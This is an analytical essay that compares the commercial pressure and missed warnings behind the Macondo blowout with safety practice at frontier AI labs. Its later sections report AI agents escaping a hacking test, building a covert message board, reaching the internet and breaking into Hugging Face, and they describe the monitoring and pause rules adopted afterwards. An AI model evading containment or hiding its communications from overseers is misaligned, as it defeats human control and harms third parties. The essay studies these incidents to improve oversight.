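Some of the best evidence of haste comes from well before the final week. Barbier found that the March 8 kick happened because BP was drilling faster than its geologists could analyze the data, or ignoring the data it had, or both. One BP geologist wrote afterward that "drilling like a bat out of hell" in such a well was "perhaps not wise". Another blamed a "we can get away with this" attitude and a "real push to make hole".

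Barbier also found a profit motive in BP's decision to drill the last 100 feet. After the mud cracked the rock, which he dated to April 4, BP spent five days strengthening the well. It then drilled on, with little or no gap between the pressure of the mud and the pressure that would crack the rock again. BP wanted to get through the whole reservoir and leave room for its measuring tools. An expert for the government called this one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years. BP's expert disagreed, but Barbier sided with the government's. In Barbier's account, drilling the extra 100 feet left debris in the hole, which buckled the casing and caused the cement to end up in the wrong place. BP did not simply choose speed, though, since it had paid for five days of repairs.

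Guide's emails show that he was thinking about cost. On the day of the blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run before the crew took measurements for the lockdown sleeve. According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*, Guide replied that they would never know whether the "million dollar flush run" had been needed and asked, "How does this get us to sector leadership?" Replies like this may have discouraged people from proposing other precautions, though Guide was not sacrificing safety in this exchange, because the cleaning run was not meant to keep the well under control.

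The people involved mostly denied that schedule and cost pressure affected them. One well site leader told investigators that the cost of the well was a concern and that he knew the rig was behind schedule. But he and almost all the others said they had felt no more pressure to hurry than usual. The usual pressure was considerable, so these denials are weaker evidence than they sound. Steve Lewis, a witness at the National Commission's November 2010 hearing, testified that pressure to make progress is "inherent in the business" and that "drillers drill against each other". The people who denied being affected also had legal reasons to do so, and they may not have noticed the influence.

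At the same hearing, Bartlit said that his team had not found a single case of anyone making "a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety" (UPI, 2010). He also agreed with about 90 percent of BP's own findings, according to *Panel*, an Associated Press story (Cappiello, 2010). Many people took this as clearing BP of cutting corners. Bartlit soon complained that reporters had read too much into his remarks, and added that when a day's work costs $1.5 million, "money enters in". *Spill panel*, a ProPublica article reprinted by Facing South, also quoted Bob Graham, the Commission's co-chairman, who saw "a compulsion to get this rig completed". Later that month, Howell (2010) reported for the news service Greenwire that a chart pulled from Bartlit's presentation gave a harsher account than he had.

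The written reports were more careful about motive. The National Commission concluded that, "whether purposeful or not", many of the decisions that raised the risk had clearly saved the companies time and money, according to International Business Times' *BP, firms made risky decisions before spill*. The Chief Counsel's team thought it reasonable to infer that the delays and overruns had affected decisions, whether the effect was "conscious or unconscious". This fits with Bartlit's remark at the hearing, which was only about conscious decisions. But the inference rests heavily on the list of nine risky decisions, which the team compiled with hindsight. BOEMRE, the agency that replaced MMS, was blunter in its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), which counted BP's "cost or time saving decisions" among the company's failings, according to PBS.

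The House committee had gone further in its letter of June 14, 2010, a month before BP capped the well. It wrote that BP appeared to have repeatedly chosen risky procedures to save time and money. It criticized five decisions: using the long string, using too few centralizers, skipping the cement log, pumping too little mud through the well before cementing, and leaving the lockdown sleeve until later. It also quoted emails from March in which the BP engineer Brian Morel wrote that the long string "saves a lot of time" and, five days later, that doing without the alternative "saves a good deal of time/money".

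Later findings supported only part of the committee's case. Barbier accepted that cost was a factor in the choice of the long string, but he found that BP's staff had debated the choice thoroughly and had other reasons for it, and that it did not contribute to the blowout. He also thought fear of cracking the rock may have been a legitimate reason for BP to pump less mud. The lockdown sleeve matters much less if the oil and gas came up inside the casing, as most investigators came to believe. But Barbier agreed with the committee about the cement log, concluding that BP had skipped it mainly to save time and money and that skipping it was a substantial cause of the blowout.

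Judge Barbier's finding of gross negligence rested mainly on the misreading of the negative pressure test. At 8:52 p.m., about an hour after Donald Vidrine accepted the test, he spoke by phone with Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a test with pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line could not be a success. The call ended at 9:02, about 36 minutes before oil and gas passed the blowout preventer. Neither man stopped the work, and at 9:14 Vidrine ordered the crew to restart the pumps. BP argued that Hafle had not been sure which part of the test Vidrine was describing, but Barbier noted that Hafle could have asked, or looked at the pressures on his own computer. BP's investigators knew about the call but left it out of their report, and Barbier inferred that they did so to avoid more blame.

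Barbier called Vidrine and Hafle's conduct an extreme departure from the care the situation required, his definition of gross negligence. He also called it reckless, so that the finding would stand under BP's stricter definition. Neither definition requires a motive, and he did not suggest that either man was trying to save money. The men on the rig had already spent almost three hours on the test, and Barbier found that the Transocean crew had taken it seriously. Schedule pressure does not easily explain why the men accepted the result.

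The finding raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled. For the 3.19 million barrels that Barbier later determined had spilled, the maximum rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. *BP's $20 billion Deepwater Horizon settlement is a Justice Department record* (Addady, 2015) reported that BP eventually agreed to pay more than $20 billion to settle civil claims by the federal government and five Gulf states.

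Money did play a part in Barbier's alternative ground for the ruling, which was that eight negligent acts together also amounted to gross negligence. He described three of them as driven by profit: drilling the last 100 feet, skipping the cement log, and using leftover crack-plugging fluid as spacer. He inferred the motive for skipping the log, largely because the people and equipment to run it were already on the rig. The evidence of a profit motive was stronger for the spacer, because he saw no operational reason for using it. He also found that the fluid had probably clogged the kill line and caused its zero reading. If he was right, a decision to save on waste disposal helped convince the men on the rig that a failed test had passed, even if none of them was thinking about cost that evening.

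## Is commercial pressure cutting safety margins in frontier labs?

Macondo investigators could read BP's emails, spreadsheets and staff evaluations. Nobody outside the frontier labs has comparable records, so the public learns about commercial pressure there from leaks and from what the companies and their staff choose to publish. Executives and researchers openly acknowledge the pressure, but it is harder to tell whether it is cutting safety margins. The best evidence that it has comes from OpenAI in 2025, though OpenAI also provided the best evidence of a lab accepting delay for safety, in 2026.

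### What a day of delay costs

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations. The Journal attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is in no immediate danger, but it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

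These figures are uncertain because annualized revenue projects a full year's sales from a short period, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it does the calculation. In October, AI stocks fell on a report that the company's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, is in a stronger position. In November it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Landymore put OpenAI's operating loss for the previous quarter at $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic had lost in its entire history. Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue. Its Neon model, released in November, has been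 well received and is gaining market share, according to Forlini. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November.

At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's daily revenue is:

$50,000,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ $137 million

This figure is an upper limit on the sales OpenAI would lose each day it held back a new model, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. The missed target gives a rough idea of how much one model can matter. If $50 billion is 20 percent below the target, the target was about $62.5 billion, and the shortfall is about $34 million a day. GPT-6.2's reception explains only part of that shortfall. But neither figure includes customers who leave for a rival during the delay and never come back.

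Delay cost BP about $1 million a day. By the break-even method applied earlier to the centralizers, a day's delay was worth the money if it cut the chance of a $65 billion accident by more than 1 in 65,000. A lab for which delay costs $34 million a day would need a reduction of about 1 in 1,900, and at $137 million a day it would need about 1 in 470. Nobody knows what the worst AI accident would cost, and a costlier accident would justify a longer delay. But for an accident of the same size, a lab's managers have much more reason than BP's did to ask whether another day of testing is worth the money.

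Another difference is that BP had to pay for its rig no matter how fast other companies were drilling, while how much a lab loses by being cautious depends on its rivals. A lab loses most when they release better models while it waits.

A few weeks' delay need not ruin a lab. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Anthropic still completed its record share sale a few months later. However, US officials had also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic may have fallen less far behind its competitors than it would have if it had stopped alone.

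### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, when it used to allow months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who also described the testing as less thorough than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* added that testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, who thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious.

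Eight sources is a good number for a story like this, and at least one of them was doing the testing. But there are two possible explanations for the shorter testing since GPT-4. OpenAI finished training that model in 2022, before ChatGPT had created a market to race for, so competition may well have shortened later tests. Testers in 2022 were also still inventing their methods, which they could later reuse and automate. OpenAI gave the newspaper the second explanation, saying that automated tests had made the work faster. Both may be true, and an outsider could separate their effects only by knowing how much time the testers had asked for.

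The number of days is also a poor guide to whether testers looked for the right things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some staff using a model trained for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests around those failures. More time with the old tests might not have helped. The noon pressure test at Macondo had the same limitation, since a good result could not rule out bad cement.

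OpenAI has since published dates that show how long one decision took. On August 7, 2026, it found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and that the model's protections were now good enough for release. In those 25 days, the company ran more tests and strengthened the protections. That is longer than the days of testing described in 2025, but it includes the work on protections, and Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

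Labs have sometimes released a model before publishing a report on its safety. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report comes late, outside experts cannot examine the results until people are already using the model, even if the tests were timely and sound.

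### Rules that the labs can rewrite

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to a comparison by the evaluation group METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as The Rundown AI noted. OpenAI added this clause in April 2025. To use it, the company must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own protections stricter than the rival's.

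The argument for the clause is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, one careful company achieves little by holding back. Every lab can make the same argument, though, so the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them. The conditions limit this danger, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the first one.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with them through its terms of use instead. In May 2026 it published a second framework to show how it meets Californian and European law. The risks it covers include "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). So OpenAI dropped a subject from its voluntary rules, then included a similar one once it had legal requirements to meet.

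The changes since last summer have been toward stricter rules. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no lab should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, without structured safety documents. It called its guidelines early and was still working on a framework to formalize them. By November, it required one review before a model could move from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

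These changes address a weakness like the one in BP's reviews, which did not cover the most dangerous stage of the work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In July its models broke out during a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

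### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its work several times between July and October. The dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the November account of OpenAI's new reviews.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Shut down a service used for training after finding that its models had broken into its research systems, then restored it with restrictions. Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
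| August 7 | Found the first evidence that Astra might be Critical, and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer than the rest |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra was Critical but had adequate protections for release |
| September 20 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet |
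| October 1 | Ended the second pause |

The summer pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". It also estimated that its new monitoring adds computing equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use. This extra computing is a safety margin in the sense used for Macondo, since most of it would be wasted if every model behaved. OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself instead of passing the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

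OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause, however, and The Next Web concluded from a chart the company had published that much of the computing power moved to other work. OpenAI gave up far less than the $1.9 billion that two weeks without any revenue would have cost, at $137 million a day. BP could not have put an idle drilling rig to other use in this way.

According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. On a strict reading, the company only partly kept that commitment. The two-week pause began in July, before the first evidence about Astra. After August 7, many Astra jobs remained on hold, but OpenAI let others continue under tighter security. This may have been sensible, since some of the jobs that continued were safety tests, but it also shows how much room the company has to interpret its own rule.

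The second pause is harder to assess. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, after introducing new safety requirements. Twenty-three days later it had to stop again because a model had reached the internet. The model may have had nothing to do with the restarted run, but the new protections had evidently left a gap. OpenAI disclosed the problem and stopped to fix it, although it could have kept quiet or made the fix without stopping. The pause is evidence that the company's safety margin was too thin in September, but also that it was willing to lose time to repair it.

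OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own defenses. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain a program. Findings like these should make it easier for OpenAI's safety staff to argue for more time.

Almost everything known about the pauses comes from OpenAI, and the company decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Helen Toner, a former board member, called the first pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the effort looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. OpenAI's revenue has since stopped growing, and its share sale is still to come, so that pressure has probably increased.

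Anthropic did not join the August pause. Its models had also gained unauthorized access during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It may have been right, because a lab with better protections has less need to stop. But a company under commercial pressure would probably reach the same conclusion, and outsiders could not check it.

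### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing this automation, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

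About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed the open letter, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The count relied on LinkedIn for company sizes, so the shares are rough. Senior staff seem to have signed more often than others.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained the problem using the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. If one slows down, the other can win its customers by going fast. If one goes fast, the other must do the same or lose customers. Each lab therefore does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so they end up in a race that neither wanted.

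This may exaggerate the reward for speed. thezvi argued that the labs spend too little on safety even for their own good, and that doing more would increase their sales. The break-even calculations for BP support the general idea that commercial pressure can lead a company to take risks that are bad for its own shareholders.

The statement is clearer evidence of pressure than investigators got from the people at Macondo, nearly all of whom said they had felt no more pressure than usual. It is weaker evidence about safety margins. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote when signing that "margins for error will become increasingly small" under international competition, but this was a worry about the future, and Carroll did not describe any test that a lab had cut short. People who can name the pressure on them may also be better able to resist it.

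OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The companies had their own reasons to support it, since none is to blame for failing to slow down if no lab can do so alone. Yet OpenAI had already paused some of its training by the time the statement came out. A lab can evidently hold back part of its work alone for a few weeks, though nobody has shown that one could do so for six months.

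### Why competition law may get in the way

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the labs to cooperate on slowing down and improving safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, argued that the companies had illegally agreed to hold back their products, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

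Under US antitrust law, a lab acting alone can normally slow down for any reason. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output, because customers lose the benefits of competition. The plaintiffs rely on this distinction. They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

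Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense for labs that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction, but the Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Courts are often more lenient toward joint safety standards, so a shared rule about how to test models would probably carry less legal risk than a shared promise to release them later.

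The plaintiffs also have to prove that the companies agreed to something. Four executives who endorse the same idea in public have not necessarily made a deal. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about letting rivals discuss their schedules. Amodei foresaw this difficulty and wrote in the essay that it would help if the government mediated such talks, or at least enabled them.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows where the legal risk would lie. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and the other developers would be told. They would then pause related work too, until everyone had taken suitable precautions. The first pause is one company's decision about its own model, but the others would be stopping because a competitor's model had failed, and a court might see that as an agreement to restrict output.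 One version is completely voluntary and depends on public pressure, which would make an agreement harder to prove but give each lab less reason to trust that the others would stop.

OpenAI has since suggested common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. It said its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a lab would pass it.

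### What outsiders cannot see

BP's most revealing documents were routine ones, such as daily comparisons with target times and successive versions of the abandonment plan. Investigators obtained them only because the well had blown out.

The public does not know what release dates managers at frontier labs set before testing began, whether they moved those dates when testers found problems, or how often they refused requests for more time. A lab that overrules its safety staff every month could publish the same framework and test results as one that never does.

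Pay is just as hard to judge from outside. Many employees of these companies hold shares, so they gain from commercial success even if no bonus depends on a release date. Once Anthropic lists on the stock market, it will have to disclose how it pays its top executives, as US companies with public shareholders must, but not how it evaluates the people who run its tests or schedule its releases. At BP, the man praised for making "every dollar" count was a wells team leader, several levels below anyone whose pay the company had to publish.

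## Do warnings reach the people who can stop the work?

In the four months before the blowout, BP and Transocean had at least three warnings that they could lose control of a well. One came from Macondo itself, one from another Transocean rig in the North Sea, and one from John Guide, BP's wells team leader. No one halted the temporary abandonment in response to any of them.

### The kick of March 8

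When the Macondo well kicked on March 8, the crew took about 30 minutes to notice, even though more fluid was leaving the well than the pumps were sending in, the mud tanks were slowly filling, and the mud was carrying more gas. Four of the people on duty also worked together on the night of the April 20 blowout, including Dewey Revette, the driller who puzzled over the pressures that day.

The Chief Counsel's team found that BP took the kick seriously. BP's own specialists analyzed it, and ten days later the company sent its Gulf drilling staff a list of lessons. BP told them to talk as soon as any indicator changed and to "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". Guide thought the crew had reacted slowly. He told the well site leaders to "up their game" and asked Transocean and Sperry Drilling to watch the well more closely.

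But BP never investigated why the crew had taken so long, according to a federal panel quoted in gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. The panel's report, published by the offshore safety regulator BSEE, describes how responsibility for investigating the kick passed from one manager to Guide, and then to an engineer who stood in for Guide after his father died. Both accounts can be true if BP's specialists studied the rock and the pressures but nobody studied the crew. Guide did ask Transocean's rig manager how to make the crew more alert to hazards. The manager replied that neither he nor anyone on the rig could think of anything new to try, and that they might need a fresh view from outside the industry.

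Guide later conceded that the extra attention lasted only until the negative pressure test. On April 20, oil and gas flowed into the well for about 50 minutes before the crew tried to close it. BP's lessons had been about drilling, and the crew had finished drilling. A 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf had found only one during well abandonment, so the crew had some reason to relax. But crews spend much less time abandoning wells than drilling them, so the study is weak evidence that abandonment is safer per hour.

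People in Houston could also have watched the well. BP paid Sperry to send live data to a room there, but used the room mainly for meetings, and nobody monitored the screens for kicks. BP was planning a better system, with a first trial due in late 2010, but that system was also for drilling.

### A near miss in the North Sea

On December 23, 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater in a well that had just passed a negative pressure test. The barrier they had tested, a mechanical valve, then failed. Oil and gas entered the well and mud spewed onto the rig. The crew closed the well in time, though nearly a metric ton of oil-based mud spilled into the sea. This near miss led to 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million.

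The crew had made the same mistakes that the Deepwater Horizon's crew would make four months later. They had routed the fluids in a way that made the returning flow hard to measure, and had attributed the signs of a kick to other work on the rig.

Transocean understood what had gone wrong. In an internal presentation, it warned that tested barriers can fail and that passing the test had "blinkered" the crew. But it discussed the presentation only with North Sea staff. On April 5 it posted an advisory about changes to its well control handbook. Every rig could open the system where it was posted, but Transocean didn't tell the Macondo crew it was there. On April 14, six days before the blowout, Transocean sent a fuller advisory only to the North Sea. Its title referred to "completion", the work of preparing a well to produce oil, and Transocean's operations manager for the Gulf admitted that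 drilling staff might not read an advisory with that label. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw either advisory.

Transocean replied that the North Sea incident was irrelevant because it involved a different barrier and a different stage of work. The Chief Counsel's team called these differences cosmetic. Transocean also said the April 5 advisory only repeated good practice its crews already knew, but the team found no evidence that the Macondo crew had taken any of the advisory's five steps, one of which was to work out in advance when the fluid in the well would become too light.

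It is harder to say whether the advisory would have prevented the blowout. The crew had heard the lessons of March 8 directly from people they worked with and still let their attention drop. But the April 5 advisory warned crews not to become complacent after a successful test, and that warning would have been more relevant to the crew on April 20 than advice about drilling.

### "Flying by the seat of our pants"

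On the morning of April 17, Guide wrote to his manager, David Sims, that four days of last-minute changes had brought the well site leaders to their wits' end. They felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He complained that "paranoia" among engineering leaders was causing chaos, and asked, "What is my authority?" He warned that the operation was "not going to succeed if we continue in this manner".

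Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice in a few minutes and that they could talk that afternoon. He asked Guide to stay positive. He wrote that they had to accept some last-minute changes because nobody could have planned for the conditions in the well.

Guide's email was a less clear warning of disaster than it seems in hindsight, and Sims's response was less dismissive. Guide did not mention a blowout, and part of his complaint was that the engineers worried too much. He had rejected the extra centralizers the day before, and the special trips to the rig that he objected to presumably included the flight that brought them. Sims also answered the question about authority, writing that purely operational decisions were Guide's and that Sims or another manager would settle any engineering dispute. Sims later said he had taken the email as temporary frustration, and Guide's other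 messages that day support that reading.

Still, Guide was right that the team was confused. BP had separated its engineers from its operations staff, and the lowest-ranking manager responsible for both was Pat O'Bryan, who ran drilling for the whole Gulf. O'Bryan already knew that plans were reaching rigs late, and had asked staff on March 21 to be ready to discuss the delays. Sims drafted a reply that began, "Nothing is going to change!" Sims and Guide were also on bad terms. Two days before the email about chaos, Guide had asked Sims whether he was going to be fired.

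The federal panel found no evidence that BP had dealt with any of these problems by April 20. The Chief Counsel's team saw no reason BP could not have stopped long enough to let the planning catch up. Instead, the rig received the final abandonment procedure on the morning of the blowout.

### Why nobody used the right to stop work

BP's rule that employees should stop work over safety concerns was easiest to use when the danger was visible. On April 10, after a load hanging from a crane injured a worker's leg, Guide suggested a "safety stand down", a pause to discuss safety. Sims agreed at once and offered as much time as Guide wanted. The federal panel found no evidence of any pause beyond the crew's usual daily meeting of a few minutes. Still, both managers had been willing to stop work over a minor injury, yet a week later neither proposed a pause to deal with the chaos that Guide described.

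The danger on April 20 was much harder to see. To stop the work, someone had to believe that the negative pressure test had failed, and the men on the rig had persuaded themselves that it had passed. BP had not told them to consult Houston about a strange result. At the National Commission's hearing, a BP executive, Mark Bly, could not point to a policy requiring such a call and called it "sort of the behavior that we expect from people". Sims and O'Bryan, both engineers, were visiting the rig during the test, but the well site leaders did not ask them about the pressures either. When O'Bryan read the "bladder effect" explanation a few days later, he replied with several lines of question marks. Donald Vidrine phoned an engineer in Houston on the evening of the test, but only after accepting the result.

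Contractors had another reason to keep quiet. A Weatherford technician described the usual attitude as "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Cathleenia Willis, who monitored well data for Sperry, did speak up on April 20, telling one of the drill crew that pumping mud to a supply boat would make it harder for her to track the fluid coming back. He said he would take care of it, but never got back to her. The colleague who took over from her was worried about how many jobs the crew was doing at once, but told nobody until after the explosion.

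BP had also made it unclear who was responsible for drilling safety. Mark Hafle, its senior drilling engineer, told investigators he had no idea who was accountable for meeting the company's drilling safety standards. Sims said it was more like "we are all accountable". The Chief Counsel's team thought giving everyone responsibility could work well for preventing everyday injuries but could leave nobody responsible for process safety.

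### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and on two press accounts of its longer technical report: Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

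| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents going online when they were not allowed to | Continued the work |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal software service the day before | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
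| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A security tool flagged more unusual activity | Began stopping tests, and found that its own agents were responsible |

The main break-in took place between July 11 and July 13, so OpenAI took about a week to learn of it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, counted the events of late May, June 27 and July 5 as missed chances to catch the agents. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research also investigated the incident, on terms that OpenAI set.

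On June 27 the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have, but the staff seem to have underestimated how much it mattered. OpenAI does not explain in its summary why they let the test continue, but the purpose of the test may have misled them. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so signs of hacking would have looked fairly normal. The North Sea crew had made a similar mistake when they attributed the signs of a kick to other jobs on the rig.

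On July 5, by contrast, the people in charge lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI wrote that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as a security problem, closed the hole they had found and had the service rebuilt. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. By July 8, the agents had made another one and were back online.

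OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nothing alerted the researchers running the test, according to Forlini.

OpenAI has been fairly frank about this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

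### How similar were the failures?

The closest parallel is between OpenAI's response on July 5 and BP's after the March 8 kick. Both companies repaired the immediate damage and went back to work before they understood why they had been so slow to see the problem. At both companies, some staff also knew things that would have helped the people making the next decision. BP's onshore engineers knew that the cement job was unusually risky, but did not stress this to the men testing it. OpenAI's internal team had seen the agents' messages five weeks before the outage.

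Both companies also had data that nobody was looking at. Six days before the blowout, a presentation to BP's drilling managers noted that early signs of trouble in a well were usually present but "invisible in the mountain of data". OpenAI had an advantage because its agents left written records of their reasoning and it already had software to search them. Extending that software to more tests takes computing power, but it is much easier than finding out what is happening at the bottom of a well.

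Transocean circulated its full account of the North Sea near miss to only one region, but OpenAI published its findings within six weeks of discovering that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Sabin. OpenAI would probably have found it difficult to stay silent, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew the cause. A better test of openness would be whether a lab also tells its rivals about a near miss that no outsider has noticed.

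There is no good evidence that commercial pressure caused OpenAI to miss the warnings. OpenAI's summary does not mention a deadline or a cost that influenced the on-call staff, and misjudging an unfamiliar danger is enough to explain why they missed the warnings. They may still have felt pressure to keep the tests running, because OpenAI is racing its competitors.

### Who can stop a test now

OpenAI says it has written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants software to eventually stop the activity automatically in the worst cases.

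BP had no equivalent of OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The men on the Deepwater Horizon carried on when they could not fully explain the pressures, and a rule like OpenAI's would have required them to stop. It would have helped most during the negative pressure test, which lasted almost three hours. A 30-minute limit would have been too long by the time Revette noticed the odd pressures at about 9:30, because the first explosion came 19 minutes later.

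The rule might not have helped OpenAI on June 27 either. It covers only the most severe alerts, and the on-call staff evidently did not think theirs was severe. They had also found a real cause for it, so it was not unexplained. Whether the rule works therefore depends largely on how OpenAI grades its alerts and whether the person grading them would be held responsible for a delay.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

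By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits Wang, a program manager, with coining the term "pacing", which employees of several labs used in their July statement.

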